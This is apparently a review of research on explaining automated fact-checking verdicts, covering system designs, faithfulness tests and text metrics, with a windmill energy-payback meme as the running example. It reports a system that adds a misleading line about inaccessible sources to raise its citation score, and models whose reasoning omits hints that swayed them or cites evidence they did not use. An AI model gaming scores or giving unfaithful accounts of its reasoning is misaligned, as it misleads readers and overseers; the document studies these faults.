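| True | Does the book behind the meme conclude that windmills in general never repay their energy? | No | 2009 book |
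| True | Do turbines exist that never repaid their energy? | Unverified | None |
| False | Can a turbine at a good site repay its energy within three years? | Yes | 2009 book |
| False | Does any study put the payback time of a wind farm below one year? | Yes | Pincelli |
| False | Do turbines repay their energy wherever they stand? | No | 2009 book |
| False | Do most turbines repay their energy during their working lives? | Unverified | None |
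| False | Do developers avoid sites with too little wind? | Unverified | None |

The classifier would receive the counts 1, 3, 1 for the questions that assume the claim is true and 2, 1, 2 for the others. Five answers contradict the claim, two support it and three are inconclusive, so a verdict of "false" or "barely true" seems likely.

The question at the top of the table is almost the claim itself, so its "yes", read literally, settles the matter, but the classifier gives it the same weight as any other "yes" in its set. The answers are also not all independent, since both answers in favour of the claim rest on one sentence in the book, and two of the five against it rest on the book's three-year figure. Altoe and colleagues noticed moderate repetition in the system's real questions too.

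The article in step 7 can fix some of this, because the LLM that writes it gets the explanation for every question as well as the verdict. A good article would read roughly as follows: "The claim is false as a statement about windmills in general. A turbine at a good site can generate as much energy as was used to build it in three years or less, and a 2024 study estimates about half a year for one wind farm. A turbine in a poor location may never do so, and the evidence does not show how many such turbines there are."

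The open questions give a fact-checker something specific to ask an expert, such as whether most turbines repay their energy during their working lives. The expert on Science Feedback's page answers that question, but the system would have skipped the page because Altoe and colleagues excluded fact-checking sites to reduce bias. Journalists can edit the list of excluded sites. If the journalist set the date limit to 2015, when the post first circulated, the system would also exclude the New Zealand study, leaving only the book.

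### What 103 journalists made of it

Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists through Prolific, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. They read a description of the process, saw an example, and then rated questions, explanations and summaries for five claims. The ten questions scored highest, averaging 3.86 on a five-point scale. Explanations of the individual answers averaged 3.65, and the summaries averaged 3.60 for covering the claim and 3.57 for supporting the verdict. The researchers report that 93% found the process trustworthy, but this includes the 31% who chose only "adequate".

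Participants also compared the system's summaries with ones by human fact-checkers. They found the system's summary more credible and rigorous in 60% of the evaluations and equally so in another 21%, but they found the two factually aligned in only 67%. Together, these figures imply that in at least 14% of the evaluations, a journalist found the system's summary no less credible than the human one even though the facts in the two did not match. The study does not establish which summary had the facts right, but it suggests that even experienced readers can't be relied on to mark a summary down when its facts diverge.

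The journalists gave opinions on finished material and did not use the system to check anything, so the study can't show that it would make them faster or more accurate. Several worried about how the system chooses its sources and deals with bias. The system takes 15 to 16 minutes per claim on an ordinary laptop.

### Writing the whole article

CheckThat!'s article-writing task gives systems the verdict and the sources the human fact-checker used. The 2026 entries differ widely in how they turn these into an article.

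The system in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several components. A retriever selects ten short passages, with at most two from any source. An LLM turns them into a plan with three to six supporting points, exact quotations and a list of caveats, then writes an article of 250 to 450 words from the plan. If the draft has too few citations, the LLM revises it. Finally, a separate program checks whether the passages support the article's sentences, adds missing citations and removes unnecessary ones. The Georgia Tech team, DS@GT, instead makes a single LLM call and uses conventional software to sort the evidence beforehand and repair the citations afterwards.

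In *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) write explanations with a program that fills in a template, not with an LLM. The program takes one sentence from each source, puts "According to" and the website's name in front of it, and adds a standard opening and ending to the list. A very small LLM only checks whether the source supports the chosen sentence. If it doesn't, the program tries the next one.

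The organisers ranked the entries by the mean of four automatic scores on 1,158 claims. Their own baseline was a single prompt to GPT-5-mini.

| Entry (rank) | Agreement with the human article | Citation precision | Citation recall | Share of sources cited | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (1) | 0.278 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| UTS (2) | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |
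| DS@GT (3) | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| SourceMinds (8) | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Baseline | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |

The template came second out of eleven and agreed with the human articles better than either of the LLM-written entries described here. Its rank reflects the scoring method more than the quality of the writing. A list of sentences beginning "According to" could quote the 2009 book on poor locations and a study on payback times, but could not explain how the two fit together. Galat and Rizoiu acknowledge that their method does not produce the prose that fact-checking journalism needs. The low agreement scores suggest that the LLM-written articles have the same gap. Hasan and colleagues conclude that their articles cite supporting evidence sentence by sentence without rebuilding the argument that leads to the verdict.

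*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2025) presents QRAFT, a system in which one LLM plans an article, a second writes it and a third acts as editor. The planner reduces each document to bullet points and writes an outline, which the writer fills in. The editor then sends the writer up to ten questions about unclear passages and lists changes to make. This cycle can repeat five times, and an article costs about six cents to produce.

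The researchers collected 12 claims about climate change and had fact-checkers rate four articles on each without knowing where they came from. On a five-point scale for whether an article was fit to publish, QRAFT scored 3.25, a single prompt to the same family of models scored 3.16, and the published human article scored 4.83. QRAFT's planning and editing therefore improved the experts' ratings very little. The single prompt scored slightly higher than QRAFT for the presentation of evidence, at 3.62 to 3.45.

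The experts' comments explain the gap. In one article, QRAFT reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels, but not how this related to the claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. It also included details irrelevant to the verdict and presented some statements as fact when they were true only in a particular context. The fact-checkers said that a complete draft saved them little time because they would have to check every line, but that it gave them ideas for structuring their own article.

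Most of these systems used small or ageing models. QRAFT ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, SourceMinds on Qwen2.5-32B, and DS@GT on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably write better articles, but it is unclear how much better, because the experts objected more to the arguments than to the style.

### Images and video

Claims that come with a picture need evidence about both the picture and the words. In AVerImaTeC, a competition for such claims, the best entry of 2026 scored 0.55 for its verdicts and 0.56 for its justifications, while the baseline scored 0.11 and 0.13. The system described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) came third, with 0.30 for justifications. In a test relevant to decomposition, storing each piece of evidence as a question with its answer, rather than as an answer alone, raised the system's verdict score from 0.31 to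 0.39 and its justification score from 0.28 to 0.31.

Text-only systems do badly on claims about images and video. Sentences like "The photo shows..." were among the three kinds that Altoe and colleagues' system misjudged most often, and the researchers recommend filtering them out beforehand. A text model can still write about a video if an article describes it. Feher and colleagues' T5 model used an article to explain that a clip "shows unrest in Nigeria's southeast, not recent violence" without processing any frames. But such a model can't provide the timestamps and screenshots that the Polish fact-checker wanted.

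### Evidence that gets lost

Later steps can't make up for a search that misses the decisive document, but an explanation can also be bad when the search succeeds. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced the evidence for 293 claims through a system built on one mid-sized open model. They first let it search tiny collections of relevant passages, and a single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have supported or refuted. The model had all the necessary evidence for 33 of these. It declined to decide on 15, and an automatic safety check overturned its verdict on the other 18.

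One claim said that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the right sentence and reasoned correctly that it refuted the claim, but gave the verdict as "supported". The safety check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A reader would have received a sound explanation with the wrong verdict.

When the researchers switched to the full collections, which held about twenty million Wikipedia passages, plus archived web pages for the real-world claims, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search strategies, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not recover the loss. Search is therefore a serious bottleneck in realistic conditions, but errors also occur after the search, and developers will miss them if they blame search for every error.

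Filtering can also discard good evidence. The DS@GT system drops documents that seem unrelated to the claim, but the program that measures relevance processes only about the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document. If the claim is about wind turbines, the system could drop a long energy report that doesn't mention them until page ten.

### Invented detail

Asking an LLM to use only the supplied text reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it. Sahnan and colleagues counted cited web addresses that were not among a system's sources. These accounted for 2.3% of citations when the model worked from a single prompt and 3.5% in QRAFT's first drafts. The simulated editor reduced the rate to 1.3%. That is low, but a single made-up source in a published article could seriously harm a fact-checking organisation.

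The software around the model can also introduce false statements. The DS@GT system adds a sentence to its articles listing the documents it filtered out as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed". Some of these documents were empty, but others were accessible and were filtered out because the program judged them irrelevant. The developers state that they added the sentence to raise the system's score for citing sources. In a published article, it would misrepresent how the claim was checked and mislead readers who wanted to repeat the check.

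After the article is finished, the SourceMinds program looks for a passage that supports each uncited sentence and links to it. The passage probably does support the sentence, but the LLM may have taken the statement from somewhere else, including its own training data.

### Arguing for a verdict already chosen

In CheckThat!'s task, in QRAFT and in Altoe and colleagues' system, the LLM that writes the article receives the verdict as an instruction. This is reasonable when the verdict comes from a human. DS@GT found that supplying the verdict raised citation precision from 0.05 to 0.21, perhaps because the model no longer had to work out a conclusion while keeping track of its sources. Agreement with the human article rose only from 0.298 to 0.311, so the verdict did little to help the model find the fact-checker's reasons.

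When the verdict is wrong, the same design produces a defence of the error. One fact-checker whom Sahnan and colleagues interviewed complained that LLMs invent arguments and web addresses just to fit the verdict. A system could also defend a wrong verdict without inventing anything. Given the verdict "true" for the windmill claim, it could quote the book's remark that payback "may be never" in a poor location and add that the meme only says "could". Every sentence would match the evidence, but omitting the good sites would make the verdict look justified. The risk is considerable in a fully automatic system. Altoe and colleagues' classifier has a soft accuracy of 0.80, so one verdict in five is at least two steps off, and the LLM still writes an article for it.

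*REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ties the explanation more closely to the verdict. The system retrieves nothing and writes both from what the model has learned. The researchers compare the model's internal activity before and after training on fact-checks. They then strengthen the changes that accompanied corrected verdicts and suppress those that accompanied verdicts training made wrong. Using 465 examples of these changed verdicts, the system reached an F1 score of 65.0 on one set of claims, compared with 61.2 for the best earlier method in the comparison. An LLM judge also rated its explanations as less misleading.

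An explanation should be consistent with its verdict, because readers get confused when the two disagree. But an explanation written without sources can't be faithful to any evidence, and it gives readers nothing to check. The model also has no information about events after its training. If the verdict is wrong, an explanation that matches it more closely makes the error more persuasive.

Hasan and colleagues, by contrast, treat the supplied verdict as open to challenge. They prompt the planner to note when the evidence doesn't support the verdict, and the writer to explain the conflict instead of rationalising the verdict. They report no separate test of whether this works, but it would be easy to supply wrong verdicts on purpose, much as TRACE's developers altered their scores, and count how many of the articles contain an objection.

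## How explanations trace the model's reasoning and uncertainty

The systems described so far write an argument for a verdict, while other research tries to explain how the model reached it. In *Towards Explainable Fact Checking*, Augenstein (2021) gave three reasons for attempting this. Fact-checking software depends on neural networks whose inner workings are hard to explain, those networks were growing, and EU law had begun to require explanations when models make decisions. She judged the solutions then available for fact-checking inadequate.

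### Highlighting the words that mattered

An early approach scores every word in the input for its influence on the verdict and highlights the words with the highest scores. Sun describes several ways to calculate the scores:

- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and measure how much the output changes.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word.
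- Surrogate methods, such as LIME, fit a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single input.
- Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.
- Attention methods use the weights that the model itself computes while it processes the text.

Attention weights are convenient because the model computes them anyway, but researchers dispute whether they show what caused a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they do not, because they could often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without retraining the rest of the model, and that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. Both points are fair, but a large weight still doesn't prove that a word caused the verdict. Testing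 that requires changing the word and running the model again.

Even a test that deletes single words can mislead. Suppose that either the "No" at the start of Evidence 1 or the words "Factually Inaccurate" in Evidence 2 would have been enough to make the model call the windmill claim false. Deleting one leaves the other, so the verdict stays the same and neither would appear to matter.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared techniques by masking the 10% of words each one scored highest, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. If a technique has found the words a model depends on, the model's performance should drop early. The study also tested whether the scores reflected the model's confidence, and whether inputs that produced similar activity inside the model received similar scores. Gradient methods did best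 overall, but different techniques could give contradictory scores to the words in the same sentence. None of the three tasks was fact-checking. The closest was deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, which is much like comparing a claim with a passage.

The researchers also measured how much the highlights overlapped with words people had marked as important. They treated this as a separate quality, because highlights that match human reasoning are easier to understand but don't necessarily explain the model's prediction. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021) presents a model trained to do well on several of these measures. Its training data included FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims written by people and checked against Wikipedia. The training brought the model's confidence in its explanations closer to its confidence in its verdicts.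 But when the model had no human explanations to learn from, it chose sentences that agreed poorly with people's choices, according to the thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022).

Highlighting single words also doesn't show how the claim relates to the evidence, and the verdict depends on that relation. "Never" in the windmill claim and "three years or less" in Evidence 1 matter because they conflict. Newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases, one from the claim and one from the evidence.

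### From conflicting phrases to an explanation of uncertainty

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, used such pairs to explain why a model is unsure, which the interviewed fact-checkers had asked for. Their method, CLUE, takes a claim and two or three passages of evidence and works in four steps:

1. **Measure the uncertainty.** The model gives each of three labels (supports, refutes or neutral) a probability. CLUE computes the entropy of these probabilities, *u* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃). Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when each has a third.
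2. **Find linked phrases.** A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights. CLUE picks the head in the final layer that matters most to the answer and reads off how strongly it links each word of the claim to each word of a passage. It does the same for each pair of passages. An algorithm for finding clusters in networks then groups the strongly linked words into pairs of phrases.
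3. **Label the relation.** An LLM, GPT-4o in the main experiments, marks each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. **Write the explanation.** The three highest-scoring pairs go into a prompt that asks the model for its verdict and then for an account of how these pairs affect its certainty.

A second version also steers the model's attention as it writes. In 100 attention heads, it cuts the weight on all words outside the chosen phrases to a hundredth of its normal value. The researchers selected these heads by switching off each head in turn and measuring the change in entropy. The steering is already on when the model states its verdict, so the explanation may describe a slightly different model from the one whose uncertainty CLUE measured.

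CLUE needs the model's probabilities and attention weights, which companies usually do not provide for closed models. It also uses attention to find the phrases, so the dispute over whether attention shows what caused a model's output applies to it too.

### How well CLUE tracks uncertainty

Sun and colleagues evaluated CLUE on 600 claims from DRUID and 600 health claims from HealthVer, using three models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into the claim or evidence, 12 times per claim, and recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention words that changed the entropy a lot.

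When the researchers asked the models to find the influential phrases, the correlation between mention and change was negative in all six combinations of model and dataset, from −0.03 to −0.13. With CLUE it was positive in all six, and with steering it reached at most 0.102, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation. For a model trained to reason at length before answering, the correlation rose from 0.12 with simple prompting to 0.18 with CLUE and steering.

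The low figures are partly due to the test. If someone inserts a random adjective before "windmill", a sensible explanation may omit that adjective even if it shifted the probabilities slightly. Inserting facts that bear on the verdict would be a better test for fact-checking.

Sun and colleagues also asked 12 people to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims. Two of the three explanations came from CLUE, so random ranking would have put a CLUE explanation first about 67% of the time. Participants ranked a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time, against 28% for simple prompting. For overall quality the figure was 68%, which is hardly better than chance. The participants also mostly disagreed with one another, so the automatic tests are stronger evidence for CLUE than the human rankings.

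In a manual check of 150 phrase pairs, 35 had at least one incomplete or unclear phrase, such as "D" in place of "vitamin D". GPT-4o gave the wrong relation for 21 pairs, and 13 of those ended up in the explanations.

### The windmill claim at 31% certainty

Warren and colleagues used CLUE to write a second explanation for the windmill verdict, this time about the model's certainty. It makes three points:

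1. Evidence 1's headline, which denies that a professor said windmills never repay their energy, contradicts the claim. This raises the certainty that the claim is false.
2. The words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" match the claim, which lowers the certainty.
3. The phrase "expended to" matches "invested in building", which also lowers it.

The first two points rely on the same headline. Its words agree with the claim only if the reader ignores the "No" in front of them. The headline also denies only that a professor made the statement, not that the statement is true. The third point shows only that both texts mention energy spent on construction. The explanation omits the best reason for doubt, which is the concession about poor locations. It also omits Evidence 2.

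This explanation is a poor guide to the evidence. It might still be faithful, since a model could really respond to matching fragments in this way. If so, a developer would learn something useful and a little worrying from it.

The score is difficult to interpret too. The instructions told participants that 99% meant very high confidence that the verdict was correct and 1% very low confidence. Most people would take 31% to mean that the verdict was probably wrong. But the score comes from entropy, and Warren and colleagues' definition specifies neither the base of the logarithm nor how they turned entropy into a percentage. They probably subtracted it from one in some form. The probability of "false" behind the 31% then depends on the formula:

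| Formula for certainty | Labels | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − entropy in bits (logarithm to base 2) | Two | 81.5% |
| 1 − entropy in bits | Three | 81.5% to 87% |
| 1 − entropy ÷ its maximum | Three | 49% to 74% |
| 1 − entropy with natural logarithms | Three | 50% to 77% |

The ranges arise because entropy also depends on how the other two labels share the remaining probability. Warren and colleagues mention only true and false in their main text, which fits the first row, but their appendix adds a third label, "not enough information". The second and fourth formulas can produce negative percentages when the model is very unsure, so they are less likely.

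In the first case, a model that gives its verdict more than four times the probability of the alternative appears to have little confidence in it. On the same scale, a probability of 60% would appear as 3% and one of 95% as 71%. In the last case, 31% could describe a model that gives two labels equal probability. A reader who doesn't know the formula can't tell whether the model is fairly confident or evenly split.

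Showing the probability of the chosen label would be clearer, but it would still be the model's own estimate. To judge how far to trust a probability of 80%, a reader needs to know how often verdicts with that probability are right.

### Removing the cited evidence

An explanation can misrepresent a model's reasoning by omitting something that influenced the answer or by citing something that did not. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call the first fault incompleteness and the second unsoundness.

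A simple test for unsoundness is to remove the evidence that the model cites and ask for a verdict again. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, did this four times in a row for claims that the evidence supported or refuted. Each time, the model gave a verdict and listed the sentences it relied on, which the researchers deleted before the next round. A model that depends on the evidence should soon switch to "not enough information", so its accuracy against the original labels should fall to zero.

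The results for FEVER show how much of its initial accuracy each model kept:

| Model | Initial accuracy | Kept after one removal | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fact-checking training | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, also trained on missing evidence | 96% | 1% | 0% |

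One claim was that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers removed the sentence that established this, a Llama model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead. In other cases, models gave no evidence or cited sentence numbers that did not exist. A reader who saw only the original answer would have had no reason to suspect that the verdict didn't depend on the cited sentence.

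The figures after one removal need some caution, because several sentences in a document may support the same claim and keeping the verdict without one of them can be justified. That justification is much weaker after four removals. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on knowledge from their training. This is plausible for famous facts, but the 89% may have another cause. Ordinary training used only claims with sufficient evidence, so the model was never trained to answer "not enough information" and may have kept choosing between the labels it was trained on.

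The last row of the table describes the researchers' remedy. They trained the model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with "not enough information" as the right answer. Accuracy on FEVER barely fell. But on a set of climate claims new to the model, accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary training. The remedy may therefore make a model too reluctant to decide on unfamiliar material. It also establishes only that the model needs the evidence to be present, and the model could still misread it.

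### Adding a fact and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers test for incompleteness in the opposite way, by adding something that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Luo and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. One question asked whether a sentence about a baseball player was plausible, and the hint was a remark that the user liked the answer "implausible". When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B named the hint as a reason 22.5% of the time and Gemma-4-12B did so 12% of the time.

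Both are small models. The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models do better. They write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and that text can at least influence the answer. But Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which leading reasoning models often followed hints without crediting them. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Across 12 reasoning models and 10,276 answers influenced by hints, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

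The faithfulness rates of about 20% and 70% come from different models, questions and scoring methods, so they don't show that faithfulness rose. The rates also depend on how the scoring determines whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0% with an LLM judge and 71.9% with a second method. Even at about 70%, the models' reasoning left out something that had influenced their answer in nearly a third of cases, so it isn't a full record of what drove them.

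These were not fact-checking tasks, but evidence from the web often contains similar hints, such as the words "Factually Inaccurate" at the start of Evidence 2. Neither windmill explanation mentions those words. If deleting them made the model much less sure that the claim was false, both explanations would be incomplete, even if they covered payback times well.

### Predicting what the model will do next

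If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Luo and colleagues used a second LLM as the predictor. It saw a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and guessed the answer to a related question. They then calculated the gain from the explanation:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

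A gain of 1 means the explanation eliminated every error, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative number means it misled the predictor. The gain was −0.08 for Qwen, which is compatible with no effect, and −0.19 for Gemma, whose explanations clearly did harm. Explanations in general may do better, because the researchers had selected questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer.

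Deleting the payback sentence from the windmill evidence would be the same kind of test. A predictor who had read that "three years or less" contradicts the claim would expect the model to become less certain without that sentence.

A model can also make such a prediction about itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this by having a model propose a change to the input that would alter its own prediction, then making the change and checking whether the prediction flips. It also measures how small the change is and whether it involves the words that people consider important. If a model proposed adding "in a poor location" to the windmill claim and then still answered "false", its explanation would be wrong.

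### Attempts to improve faithfulness

Researchers usually try to make the explanation match the verdict. Luo and colleagues instead base the verdict only on the parts of the question that the explanation cites as reasons. They delete everything else, put the shortened question to the model in a new conversation, and use the second answer, which a hint missing from the cited reasons can no longer influence.

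The test compared how much each piece of information affected the answer with how often the explanations cited it as an influence. On the questions with hints, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion helped less, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.57.

In fact-checking, this method would have helped by removing "Factually Inaccurate" from the windmill evidence. But it would also have deleted the line about poor locations, because the explanation of certainty left that out too. The second verdict would then be consistent with its explanation but based on worse evidence. The method is better suited to irrelevant influences, such as a job applicant's gender, than to relevant evidence that the model overlooked.

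Other researchers have models debate the explanation. In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), two models look for errors in a draft explanation, one with a list of error types and one without. Each revises its criticism after reading the other's, until a judge model decides that they agree or the debate reaches its round limit. A fourth model then rewrites the draft. Kim and colleagues call the result more faithful, but they mean that it agrees better with the evidence, which is fidelity.

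People checked 20 explanations from each method and found six free of errors after a debate, compared with four when the model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote in one go. Debate also reduced the total number of errors from 25 to 17, which is somewhat better evidence in its favor. Asking the model to reason step by step before writing produced 42 errors and only one error-free explanation. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a debate would still only compare one text with another, so it could correct a misquotation but not reveal that the verdict depended on the word "No".

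In *Tool-MAD* (2026), the debate produces the verdict itself. Two debaters with different search tools argue about the claim, and if they do not converge, a judge reads the whole exchange and decides. The transcript then records what the judge read, which is more than an explanation written afterwards can offer. But the judge is also an LLM, and the transcript does not show which arguments influenced its decision.

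### Whether a reader of sound evidence needs faithfulness

Someone who wants to know whether windmills generate more energy than it takes to build them may not care what happened inside the model. If the sources are good and the argument follows from them, the conclusion stands even if the model reached it by recognising an old meme. Readers also accept articles by human fact-checkers, which leave out many steps too. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment relied on the evidence more than on anything else the system showed them. On this view, the effort spent on faithfulness would be better spent on search and accurate quotation.

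The argument works only if readers can judge the evidence, but they see only the evidence the system selected. A model that reaches a verdict from memory and then looks for passages to support it can leave out evidence against it, much like a writer who has to defend a wrong verdict. A system that gets old claims right without using its evidence may also fail on new ones, and its explanations would look the same whether the verdict was right or wrong.

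Much of this concerns the system as a whole, so a reader does not necessarily need a faithful account of each verdict. It might be enough to know that the system stopped giving verdicts when its developers removed the evidence from a large number of claims. A reader who knows this and checks the sources could reasonably settle for an explanation with fidelity. A reader who accepts verdicts without opening the sources depends much more on the system working as described.

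Explanations of uncertainty differ because they describe the model. Whether a turbine at a good site repays its energy within three years doesn't depend on the model, but the statement that a phrase lowered the model's certainty is true only if the phrase had that effect. Without faithfulness, CLUE's output could still usefully point a fact-checker to a conflict between two sources, but it would not explain the 31%.

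## How the text of an explanation is scored

To test faithfulness, researchers have to rerun the model, often many times. Most developers score only the finished text, which takes less work and lets them compare it with what journalists write. These scores can show that an explanation lacks fidelity or plausibility, but not how the model reached its verdict.

### Counting shared words

The most common score, ROUGE, compares a generated explanation with a reference, usually one that a journalist wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Each version has a precision *P* (the share of the generated text that appears in the reference), a recall *R* (the share of the reference that appears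 in the generated text) and a combined score, F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Suppose the reference is "A well-sited turbine repays its energy within three years" and a model writes the same sentence with "never" before "repays". Nine of the model's ten words appear in the reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 0.9. All nine reference words appear in the model's sentence, so recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.95, although the meaning is reversed. ROUGE-L gives the same result. ROUGE-2 drops to 0.82 because "never" separates "turbine" from "repays", but a harmless word like "usually" would lower it just as much. "In good locations, windmills generate what went into building them in under 36 months" has the right meaning but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

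Scores for real explanations fall within a narrow range. Atanasova and colleagues got a ROUGE-1 score of 28.1 out of 100 by copying the first four sentences of each PolitiFact article. Software that was given PolitiFact's summary and picked four sentences to match it scored only 43.6. Their two trained models scored about 35, so the 0.6-point difference between them is weak evidence of which one explains better.

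A worse explanation can get a higher score. In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) tested several models on health claims that came with journalists' explanations. Vicuna-13B, which they trained on those explanations, had a ROUGE-1 score of 36, while GPT-4, which was given only instructions, scored 25. Annotators checked whether each of 52 explanations per model led them to the right verdict, included everything important, and added nothing that was not in the source. GPT-4's explanations passed all three checks 77% of the time and Vicuna's 37%. The journalists' own explanations passed only 25% of the time, so Vicuna had learned to imitate texts that the annotators did not rate highly.

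That result is a little unfair to the journalists. Annotators found "extra" information in half of their explanations, but the annotators were comparing the explanations with a machine-written summary of the article, and journalists also draw on other sources. Still, the result shows how much ROUGE depends on a good reference.

### Comparing meanings

Embedding measures are designed to give credit for paraphrases. BERTScore, the best known, represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. "Windmills" would get credit for matching "turbine", but the sentence with "never" would probably still score very well because nine of its ten words have a near-perfect match.

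There is little evidence on how well embedding scores match people's ratings of fact-checking explanations. The closest comparison is in *Vichara* (2026), which covers explanations of Indian appeal judgments. Legal experts rated 25 explanations from each of four models and preferred those from GPT-4o-mini. The automatic metrics included ROUGE and BERTScore, and Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on most of them.

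### Checking for contradictions

Entailment models do not need a reference. They take two pieces of text and predict whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be too), contradicts it or does neither. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, used them to measure three properties. For an explanation with sentences *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a claim *C*:

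- **Strong global coherence:** every sentence entails the claim (*e*ᵢ ⊨ *C* for every *i*).
- **Weak global coherence:** no sentence contradicts the claim (*e*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*C* for every *i*).
- **Local coherence:** no two sentences contradict each other (*e*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*e*ⱼ for every *i* and *j*).

These definitions suit true claims better than false ones, since a good explanation of a false claim has to contradict it. Kotonya and Toni therefore count a contradiction as neutral when the claim is false. As a result, no explanation of a false claim can fail the weak test, and an explanation can pass the strong test only by supporting the claim. An explanation that only reworded the windmill meme would pass all three tests.

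Five people also judged explanations for 25 claims. The table compares the percentage of explanations they passed with the range of percentages from three entailment models, which scored all 1,183 claims in the test set.

| Explanations by | Strong: people | Strong: models | Weak: people | Weak: models | Local: people | Local: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 76.8 | 1.3–8.7 | 98.4 | 75.9–87.6 | 65.6 | 52.1–55.2 |
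| Summariser trained on other topics | 53.6 | 0.5–8.3 | 88.8 | 76.4–89.5 | 58.1 | 48.0–51.3 |
| Summariser trained on health claims | 60.4 | 0.6–7.6 | 76.8 | 76.2–89.7 | 59.3 | 60.1–64.6 |

Kotonya and Toni conclude that entailment models are a poor substitute for people on strong coherence but a reliable one on weak and local coherence, though they want a larger study to confirm this. The table supports their conclusion about strong coherence better than their conclusion about the other two. People rated the two summarisers 12 points apart on weak coherence, while each entailment model scored them within a point of each other. On local coherence, people rated the journalists highest, but all three models gave the highest score to the summariser trained on health claims.

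The choice of entailment model also affects the scores. Kotonya and Toni did not publish their implementation of the coherence measures, so Zarharan and colleagues rebuilt them and ran them with a newer model. On nearly the same data, the journalists' explanations now scored 22.0% for strong, 93.0% for weak and 75.2% for local coherence. Very short explanations also have an advantage, because a one-sentence explanation has no second sentence to contradict. A Llama model given a few examples had the highest weak coherence, at 94.3%, but its explanations passed the annotators' three tests only 33% of the time. Its whole explanation for the claim that the Obama administration had shut down America's missing-child alerts was one sentence denying it.

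### How far human raters agree

Researchers usually judge automatic scores against human ratings, but people often disagree about explanations. Atanasova and colleagues had three annotators rank explanations on four criteria: coverage (including every important point that contributes to the fact-check), non-redundancy (avoiding repetition and irrelevant material), non-contradiction (containing nothing that contradicts "the claim and the fact check"), and overall quality.

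They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.26 for coverage, 0.18 for non-redundancy, −0.10 for non-contradiction and 0.32 for overall quality, all far below the 0.67 they give as the usual minimum. The wording may have made non-contradiction harder to judge, because an explanation can't agree with both a false claim and the fact-check that rejects it.

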